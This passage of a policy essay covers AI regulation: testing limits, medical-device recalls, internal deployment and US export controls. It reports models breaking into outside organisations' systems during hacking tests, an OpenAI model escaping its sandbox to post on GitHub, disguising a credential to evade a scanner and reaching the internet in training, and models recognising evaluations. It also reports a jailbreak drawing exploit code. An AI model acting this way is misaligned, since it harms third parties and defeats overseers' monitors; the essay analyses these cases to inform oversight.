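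Representative sampling also works on a model that nobody understands. Suppose the toy's maker draws 3,000 requests at random from those children actually make, and the toy handles all of them safely. The maker can then be 95% confident that the toy would mishandle fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such requests. If children often phrase dangerous requests without the word "help", the sample will probably expose the faulty shortcut.

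A regulator can therefore learn something from a test. But the result in the toy example holds only if later requests come from the same mix, the model stays the same, and it behaves in the test as it does elsewhere. The result is also of little use for predicting deliberate misuse. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be acceptable for innocent questions, but a criminal can try 10,000 wordings and keep the one that works.

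Repeated testing is a further problem, and Stanovsky and colleagues cite it as a reason why more realistic benchmarks are not enough. If a model must answer 90 of 100 questions correctly and its true success rate is 85%, it has about a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the developer tests ten slightly different versions, none of them better, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%, assuming their results are independent. A regulator can reduce this risk by using fresh questions each time and counting the failed attempts.

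### Human oversight or a warning label

Stanovsky and colleagues would regulate uses of AI in two tiers, with regulators deciding which uses belong in each. Where a malfunction would be too serious, as in medical devices or border control, no AI could act on its own, however well it scored on tests. A human operator would have to oversee it and answer for the result. For uses with acceptable risks, such as games and spam filters, companies would attach warning labels like those on cigarettes.

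The proposal does not rely on testing the model alone, but the mixed results of doctors working with AI suggest that regulators would still have to test whether the operator's oversight helps. Stanovsky and colleagues recognise the danger that operators will become a "rubber stamp" and call for research on it. If a regulator put driving in the top tier, the rule would also require a person to supervise every Waymo car, whatever its driving record.

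### Recalls of AI medical devices

The FDA records both clearances and recalls of medical devices, which allows a rough check on whether tests are informative. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices to the agency's recall database in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They found that 60 devices (6.3%) had been recalled, in a total of 182 recall events. Of those events, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices that the FDA cleared by the same route. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the 182 events.

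Many of the devices in these early recalls had been through little testing on patients, so the recalls may reflect a lack of testing rather than a failure of it. Nearly all the devices reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, under which a manufacturer must show "substantial equivalence" to an existing device but does not have to run a new trial on people. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports in its title how few cleared devices had been tested this way.

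Clinical testing appears to give regulators some information about which devices will later be recalled. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high (plausible range 1.6 to 4.7) for devices with no reported clinical validation as for devices with it, after adjusting for the type of company, the clearance period and the medical specialty.

A later study makes the link look less certain. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for devices with one. But much of this gap disappeared when the researchers accounted for other features, such as whether the product combined software with hardware. In their model, the chance that a typical device is recalled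 within a year is 4.9% if it has no clinical study and 3.7% if it has one. The uncertainty around each estimate is much larger than the difference between them.

Together the two studies modestly support the view that clinical tests help, but companies that run these tests may also be more careful in other ways. Recalls are a crude measure of failure too, since a company may fix software without a formal recall, and a device that gives poor advice may stay on sale if nobody notices.

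Ren and colleagues also found that the most commonly reported problem with the recalled devices concerned how people used them. A developer who tests software on stored scans will not find out that hospital staff misunderstand its output. Lee and colleagues suggest making clearances expire unless the manufacturer supplies data that confirm the first decision.

### Models that attacked real systems

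Frontier models provide better evidence for the critics. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The company's September assessment added a fourth incident, from January. In each test, the model had to find a secret on a practice machine. It was told it had no internet access, but the outside company that built the tests had mistakenly left the connection open.

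In the most serious case, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 registered an account on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used a password or key that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly called the environment a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was real.

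In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target, recognised that it was real, and attacked it anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. In a separate incident, an unreleased research model mistook the internet for a full replica, and stopped when it realised its mistake. In the remaining incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying to abandon the task.

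Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had said they were in a simulation, but it later withdrew that explanation. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue and was reckless in pursuing its task.

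Pre-release checks had found milder versions of this behaviour, such as Claude Fable 5 reasoning its way into fixing prices in a simulated business, but had given no sign of anything this severe. Anthropic's staff had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. All four incidents took place in Anthropic's pre-release tests, so they show that one group of tests failed to predict behaviour in another.

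In one case, tests before release gave a warning that was too weak to act on. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 but gave only one of them practice at accepting failure when a task was impossible. The version without this practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, which look for harmful or unintended behaviour, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version more useful, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the practice a mistake.

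After the incidents, researchers built a simulated copy of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had written that something about the situation was fake, and this time it was right. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far the newer models' better results would apply on the real internet.

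Isolating the test computers better cannot help when a model needs the internet to do its work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions.

### When a model recognises a test

Mythos 5 caused harm while describing its surroundings as fake. A model might also behave better when it recognises a test, and so be approved when it should not be. Learner drivers also take more care with an examiner in the car, but examiners have long experience of how people drive after the test.

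In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Their main measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. These results show that models can recognise tests when asked, but not how often they think about this unprompted or whether it changes what they do.

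Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier study in which only five of 25 models shifted their willingness to comply with requests by more than 1%. It also cites research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. But *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link spontaneous recognition of a test to more refusals and inflated safety scores. It also describes experiments in which researchers changed how often a model complied with harmful requests by altering its internal signals about being tested.

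These findings can all be true, since models differ and may recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. Even the suspicion that a model recognised a test may make the result unusable to a regulator. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. An approval law would have to specify whether a developer may release a model after an evaluator declines to assess it for this reason.

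### Running out of hard tests

Tests of ability are less vulnerable to this kind of deception, because a model that can't do a task usually can't pretend to have done it. But evaluators need tasks hard enough to separate strong models from stronger ones. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law had applied to models with time horizons above 24 hours, METR could not have said with confidence whether it covered this one.

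In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remained weaker where success depends on judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR staff, who considered none of them useful.

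High scores on tidy tasks can therefore overstate what a model will do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths estimated from benchmark scores with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The tasks differ, so these ratios do not measure testing error alone, but they are a good reason not to use benchmark scores directly as forecasts of workplace performance.

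### Combining tests with other evidence

Tests are much better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out. A model that breaks into a well-defended practice network has shown that it can, but a model that fails may have had poor instructions or too little time, or may have held back. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because its tests could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent that July. Neither company needed an exact forecast of misuse to justify the extra safeguards.

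A safety case is a structured argument, based partly on test results, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. For a model that does security work, the developer might argue that the model rarely attacks systems outside its task, that the network would contain it if it did, and that a monitor would stop it if the network failed. Each claim needs its own evidence, and adding more claims helps little if they all depend on similar tests. Li and colleagues describe evaluations as the main evidence for safety cases across the industry.

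Suppose a network fails to contain a dangerous action 1 time in 100, and a monitor misses 1 in 10. If the failures are independent, the action gets past both 1 time in 1,000. But the same cause may defeat both. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews records afterwards on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. If a monitor nearly always misses the actions that the network fails to contain, the combined risk stays close to 1 in 100.

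Monitoring can still correct a wrong forecast. Anthropic found that newer monitors, which can stop a model while it is working, reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. It also found that the filters that normally block hacking requests to Claude Fable 5 would have stopped the three incidents it studied most closely. But the company did not discover the January incident until August, after its first search had missed it. A seven-month delay would be too long for a model that could do irreversible damage. Developers also cannot monitor an open-weight model that someone else is running.

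### Scoring predictions against incidents

A public record of forecasts would do more than further debate about benchmarks to settle whether tests before release predict behaviour after it. Before each release, the developer and an outside evaluator would state the probability of specified incidents, such as unauthorised access to an outside system, over the next year. A separate body would later record which incidents occurred. For a fair comparison, each forecast would have to state the model version, its safeguards and the amount of use assumed.

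The Brier score is one way to grade such forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the incident happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose 5 of 100 releases lead to an incident. Someone who ignored all tests and gave every release a 5% chance would score 0.0475. An evaluator who gave ten releases a 40% chance and the other 90 a 1% chance would score about 0.034 if four incidents came from the first group and one from the second. In that case the tests would have helped distinguish riskier releases from safer ones. If evaluators could not beat the 5% guess over many releases, regulators would have little reason to base approval on their tests.

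Medicine is closer to having such a record. *PROACTIVE-AI* uses the histories of about 1,300 FDA-cleared devices to examine whether features known in advance can predict recalls. Frontier developers release far fewer models, so a useful record would have to include less serious events, such as a model's attempts to leave a test environment. It would also need reliable reports of incidents, including those during internal use. If evaluators forecast an incident, the developer may add safeguards that prevent it, which would make the forecast look wrong. Evaluators should therefore forecast behaviour both with and without the safeguards, and check the forecast for behaviour without them in a contained environment. Even a long record of small incidents might be little help in predicting a catastrophe that has never happened.

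## What do rules at one stage miss?

Even a test that perfectly predicted a model's behaviour would not prevent damage the model did before the test or after someone altered the model. Rules at any single stage have a similar gap. Supporters of data rules prefer the earliest stage because a developer can still leave a document out of the training data. Supporters of approval prefer release because a single company still holds the model, and supporters of rules on use would wait until the harm is visible. Each group is largely right about its own stage, but it is harder to determine what can go wrong at the other stages.

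### Harm before there are customers

Rules on release and use can miss dangers that arise before customers get the model. The developer's staff may have already used it for months, and they can give it source code, research tools and large numbers of chips that few customers could offer. The model may also have fewer safeguards at this stage than the finished product. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have completed their safety training.

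Such a model can break into other people's computers, as several did in 2026. If staff let it write training code and run experiments, it could also pass any hidden fault to the next model before outsiders have seen either one.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes staff trials of a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one exercise, staff told it to post its results only to Slack, an office chat service, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other people had already copied the method, and several later record-setting entries credited it.

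In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them when its program ran. OpenAI's earlier tests had not captured this behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed some of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. Internal use is a good way to find such faults, but the GitHub case affected the public before the company could react.

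Outside safety testing may happen even later. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) reports that developers gave different answers when asked whether this testing came before or after broad internal use.

### OpenAI's autumn pause

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model reached the internet during training. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the model was practising searches on a stored copy of the web when it found a gap in the filter that controls which web addresses a computer can look up. It used the gap to reach a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI had written a safety case, but had assumed in it that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would notice if it did.

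OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks in the summer, after the break-in at Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the procedure OpenAI then adopted. Monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the run if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The run can therefore continue for up to an hour after detection, which is as long as the earlier model needed to get out of its sandbox.

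OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. It had cut off live internet access for that training and set its strongest models to attack its own containment. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways for supposedly isolated tasks to communicate. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, reported several more weaknesses. KSL also reports that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

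In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system for stopping models. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, not counting the time it takes to notice a problem. It also halts output if the system itself fails. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* adds a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

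OpenAI can weaken most of these measures later, and its competitors need not adopt them. Lorica, who is cautious about new AI regulation, would support concrete security requirements for training, monitoring for unauthorised activity and compulsory reports of serious internal incidents. Support from a sceptic suggests that this gap may be the easiest to close.

### What the law requires inside the company

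California's SB 53 covers internal use. A large frontier developer must explain in its published framework how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

But SB 53 doesn't require anyone to approve internal use or test a model before staff start using it. The transparency report is due only when the developer makes the model available to outsiders. A developer with revenue below $500 million doesn't have to produce the framework or the summaries, however capable its model is.

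The law's definition of a critical incident leaves another gap. It covers cases of actual harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that simply finds an unguarded route to the internet probably wouldn't qualify.

In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold, which can happen before training ends. The code of practice that several large developers have signed also covers risks during development. But the EU's main duties for general-purpose models apply once a company places a model on the market. Under the AI Act's recitals, a model used purely for internal processes does not count as on the market if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's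 rights. A company that kept its best model for internal research could argue that the main duties did not apply.

That argument might fail after an accident, because Herbosch concluded that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under EU rules. Ansari cites a legal analysis in which Pistillo finds only narrow exceptions for AI systems in internal use. Ansari still considers the practical details undeveloped for models that are already running.

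### Caps on research and waiting periods

Security rules could keep a model inside the company without slowing its work on a stronger successor. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offers several tentative proposals for this, drafted in about a week.

One proposal would require a company to devote minimum shares of its computing power to certain uses. For example, it might have to devote 70% to serving customers and 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research, which makes models stronger. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Auditors would then have less need to decide what counts as safety work, because a company would be reluctant to publish discoveries that help its competitors.

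A cap on the share of computing power that a company uses for capability research does not limit the total amount it uses. If a company cuts this share from 66% to 20% and then expands to 3.3 times as many chips, it can do as much capability research as before. Lifland and colleagues therefore propose that the government measure the models' abilities and adjust the shares.

Another proposal is a waiting period, under which a company could use a model to automate AI research only if the model had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. This would slow progress and delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor's aims. Researchers would have to work with a model that might be two or three versions old. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as "finished training" for a model that its developer updates every month.

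In the long term, Lifland and colleagues would prefer a rule that limits the risk itself, for instance to less than a 1% chance per month of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. A company that stayed just under that limit for a year would run a risk of about 11% (1 − 0.99^12), which most people would find far too high. Nobody can measure the risk that precisely, and Lifland and colleagues concede that subjective assessments leave room for malice or incompetence in government.

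### How an auditor would check the logs

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how to check that a company is keeping to a cap on research. The company would record who started each job on its chips, which chips the job used and for how long. For research jobs, it would also keep the code and datasets. For customers' requests, it would record whether the answers were later used for training, but it would not keep transcripts where the customer's contract forbids it.

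The company would next convert its use of different chips to a common unit, and AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. Every two weeks, the company might publish the totals, an estimate of the error, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it classed as unrelated to capabilities. It would pick these projects at random, with larger ones more likely to be picked, and an outside auditor would check the report.

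Suppose 10% of the computing power a company reports as other research is used for disguised capability research. If an auditor samples 30 projects, the chance that at least one is disguised is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If the share is only 2%, the chance falls to 45% for one report, but rises to 91% over four. The auditor still has to recognise the disguised project from its description.

Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat, which could run experiments on outside chips or label capability research as something else. They think extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a regulator could tolerate the error under a 20% cap, but it would exceed a 5% cap entirely.

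It is also hard to define what such rules cover. Lorica asks whether a ban on self-improving AI would cover a coding agent that improves a training program, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Dean and Larsen have no precise definition of capability research, but think the exact line matters little as long as the definition covers all work that greatly improves the company's models. The auditor would then have to predict which research will be useful, and researchers themselves often get this wrong.

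Lorica also doubts proposals to require three to nine months of public use before a model is allowed to do internal research, because customers may never discover what it would do with a laboratory's tools. This objection is weaker against the proposal by Lifland and colleagues, because its waiting period starts when training ends and is meant partly to allow more time.

### When customers change the model

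After release, a customer can fine-tune a model, connect it to email or a payment account, or pay for it to work much longer on each question. Suppose a regulator clears a model that answers questions about medicines, and a clinic then connects the model to its prescribing software. A wrong answer can then become a prescription without a nurse questioning it first.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot find out how much compute that was, and the model is in the systemic-risk category, the limit is one third of 10^25 FLOP.

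The table applies the test to the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, which took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The limit is therefore 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The costs assume the same chip prices as before.

| Change | Training compute | Share of original | Chip cost | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train away refusals with 10 million tokens | 2.4 × 10^19 | Under a millionth | $33 | No |
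| Add 100 billion tokens of medical text | 2.4 × 10^23 | 0.7% | $330,000 | No |
| Add 6 trillion tokens of general text | 1.4 × 10^25 | 40% | $20 million | Yes |
| Add tools and more run-time computing | None | 0% | No training cost | No |

The cheapest change in the table could easily be the most dangerous. Lowering the limit would not solve this, because any limit low enough to cover the $33 change would also cover thousands of small firms that adapt models for harmless purposes. The test works better for deciding who should document a large amount of new training. Regulators need other rules for small changes that remove safeguards, and for tools that give a model more power.

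### Controls while a model is running

Companies that host models can watch for some of these changes. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of the twenty measures that Ansari rated, but a measure can receive the top rating before it is reliable enough for a regulator to depend on. The ratings also depend partly on judgement, since a second rater gave the same rating on five of the seven measures they checked.

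OpenAI's session monitor for its long-running model, for example, can already pause the work and ask the user to look more closely. Rules could also require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks do, though this is harder for small, often automated requests than for training runs.

Ansari also considers who might try to defeat a measure. A user can spread suspicious requests over many accounts, and a company selling access can lie about which model it is running. Someone who fine-tunes a model can remove its built-in safeguards, but checks on the host's platform can remain in place. Regulators could therefore require hosts to keep logs, monitor dangerous activity and suspend accounts now, while treating the results with some caution. The law would also have to restrict who can read the logs.

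A developer that finds a problem with a model it hosts can restrict particular users, limit how often people can use the model, remove some of its functions or shut it down (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023, *Deployment corrections*). All of these depend on the developer keeping control of access.

### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies or require anyone to switch to a safer version. Even OpenAI's GitHub post spread before the company could close it, and far more people would download a popular model.

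A criminal who runs an open model has no account for a company to suspend. But keeping models on company servers would not stop every attacker, because some could steal accounts or buy access from resellers. Better security at hospitals, banks and other targets would help against attackers using either kind of model.

There are also good reasons to publish weights. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to a supplier. Researchers can examine the model's internal workings, as many have done to study whether models recognise tests. A small firm can build a product without worrying that its supplier will raise prices or withdraw the model. In June 2026 the US government banned access to Anthropic's Mythos worldwide, then lifted the restrictions at the end of the month (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026, *The Next Mythos Moments*). Nobody could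 have blocked access to an open model already on its users' computers, so the inability to recall copies protects honest users as well as criminals.

Defenders of open models add that rules on use still apply. A bank that rejects borrowers unfairly breaks the same lending law whether it rents its model or downloads it. This argument is strong for banks and hospitals, which regulators can inspect and fine, but much weaker for anonymous attackers, who already ignore the law.

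How much this matters depends on how quickly people can defend themselves. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that software companies may need only a few weeks' warning to repair weaknesses that a model has found, whereas vaccines and stocks of protective equipment take much longer. They want government evaluators to test open models on the assumption that attackers will remove the built-in safeguards, but they recognise that this could make the standard for release prohibitively high. Such a high standard would be easier to justify for models that can help make biological weapons than for those that mainly help criminals write familiar kinds of malicious software.

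Combining rules at several stages would cover more of these risks, because the gaps fall in different places.

| Where the rule applies | Risks it can catch | Risks it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Illegal copying, privacy violations, scarce dangerous facts | General abilities, knowledge that users add later |
| Training run | Very large runs, before the model exists | Strong models trained with little computing power, gains at run time |
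| Internal use | Escapes, theft, unsafe models building their successors | Misuse by customers, changes to published weights |
| Release | Dangerous abilities that testers can measure | Earlier accidents, later changes |
| Use | Unfair loans, wrong diagnoses and other harm by known organisations | Criminals, harm before there are customers |
| The company | Poor security and broken procedures at large developers | Small developers, altered copies of open models |

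## Can existing legal powers be turned on AI models?

Passing new laws to fill these gaps may take years, so it matters what governments can do with existing powers. Some of these powers clearly work on parts of the AI business. The FTC has made companies delete models, and discrimination law applies to a bank's lending software. It is less clear whether a government can use an old law to take a general-purpose model off the market. In June 2026 US officials did this with export controls, which were designed mainly for goods and technical documents. Critics think such powers work poorly on software services. Just Security argues that export rules suit separate transfers of fixed information between known parties, not a system that can produce endless new answers for anonymous users.

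### How export controls work

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain items abroad. In the US, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require these licences, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the regulations. They cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Blueprints for an advanced chip-making machine can count as technology even when a company emails them.

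An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. If a company in Texas shows controlled blueprints to an engineer from India who is not a permanent US resident, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally publishes a list of controlled items, but it can also send a single company a letter saying that the company now needs a licence. The letter can be confidential and takes effect without public comment. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

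In January 2025, just before President Biden left office, BIS extended the published controls to the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. By June 2026, the government was therefore enforcing no published export rule on AI models.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the model's hacking abilities prompted President Trump to sign Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It told agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to show these models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to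 other trusted partners. This period comes before the release to partners, not the later public release, as some press reports had it. The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the government.

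On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The company would need a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, even inside the US. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreigners in the United States, such as a French student in Boston. Even a check that wrongly admitted only one foreign user in a thousand would have let in 100,000 people the order excluded if 100 million foreigners had tried to use Fable 5.

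The two sides disagree about what led to the order. Rozenshtein reports that Sacks said the jailbreak could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It later reported that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

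If Anthropic's tests are accurate, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government has not published evidence against it. A better argument for the order is that one successful jailbreak might have meant that others were possible, and officials had to decide before anyone could check.

### How access returned

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Lutnick explained that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

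To restore access to its models, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also interrupts more harmless programming work. The company also agreed to look for and report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases future models (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Commerce reserved the right to require licences again if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

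Export law does not cover how an AI company should design its filters or schedule its releases. The government obtained these concessions because Anthropic badly needed its products back. The concessions may be sensible, but an official could use the same pressure to demand something unrelated to security.

### Requests and an unpublished framework

While Anthropic's models were offline, the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the request came from two White House offices, and that it was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI released the model on 26 June to about 20 organisations that the government had approved, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

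OpenAI said it had agreed to a short-term step and did not want such a process to become the default, because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and other users. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had planned an open launch. The government approved a broad release on 8 July.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order against Anthropic made the request to OpenAI an implicit threat. Nobody outside OpenAI can know how much the threat affected its decision, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight. A request is also harder to challenge than an order, because a court has little to review once a company agrees.

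The framework promised in the June executive order was due by 1 August. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was finished but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The next day officials went through it with selected companies. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework excludes open models and covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state of the art".

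Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026). In September, more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the August preview. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and who had seen it.

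There are good reasons to keep some tests secret, since developers could train their models to pass published ones and attackers could learn from them. These reasons do not apply to the deadlines, the names of the officials who decide, or the procedure for companies to contest a result.

The White House still relies on voluntary promises. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a commitment to internal controls and independent audits.

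### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

The legal dispute over the June order is mainly about whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it. A Fable 5 user sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites BIS's 2016 statement that potential access to technology is not a "release" if it does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands.

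Commerce could answer that access is similar to a transfer, because a foreign laboratory could use it to distil the model, or copy it through its answers. The Harvard essay counters with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct human-readable source code from it. It would be odd to treat the possibility of distillation more strictly.

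Rozenshtein suggests a theory that avoids this problem. An individual answer might be controlled technology if it contained information someone needed to develop or use a controlled hacking tool. The user receives the answer, so a transfer clearly takes place. But this theory supports banning only dangerous answers, and Fable 5 also gave harmless ones about topics such as recipes and tax returns. To justify blocking all of them, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, and the two sides disagreed about that.

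Controlling the weights would be easier to defend legally, since they are the model itself. But Fable's users never receive the weights, so controlling only those would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warns that some of those employees might be the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

The June letter cited two specific powers, one of which covers exports that might help military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. The order required a licence for every foreign person in the world, whether or not they had links to such an agency. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern, but says a licence requirement this broad is unprecedented on these grounds.

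The letter's other power allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process in the law that grants this power. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and that the law did not require them to.

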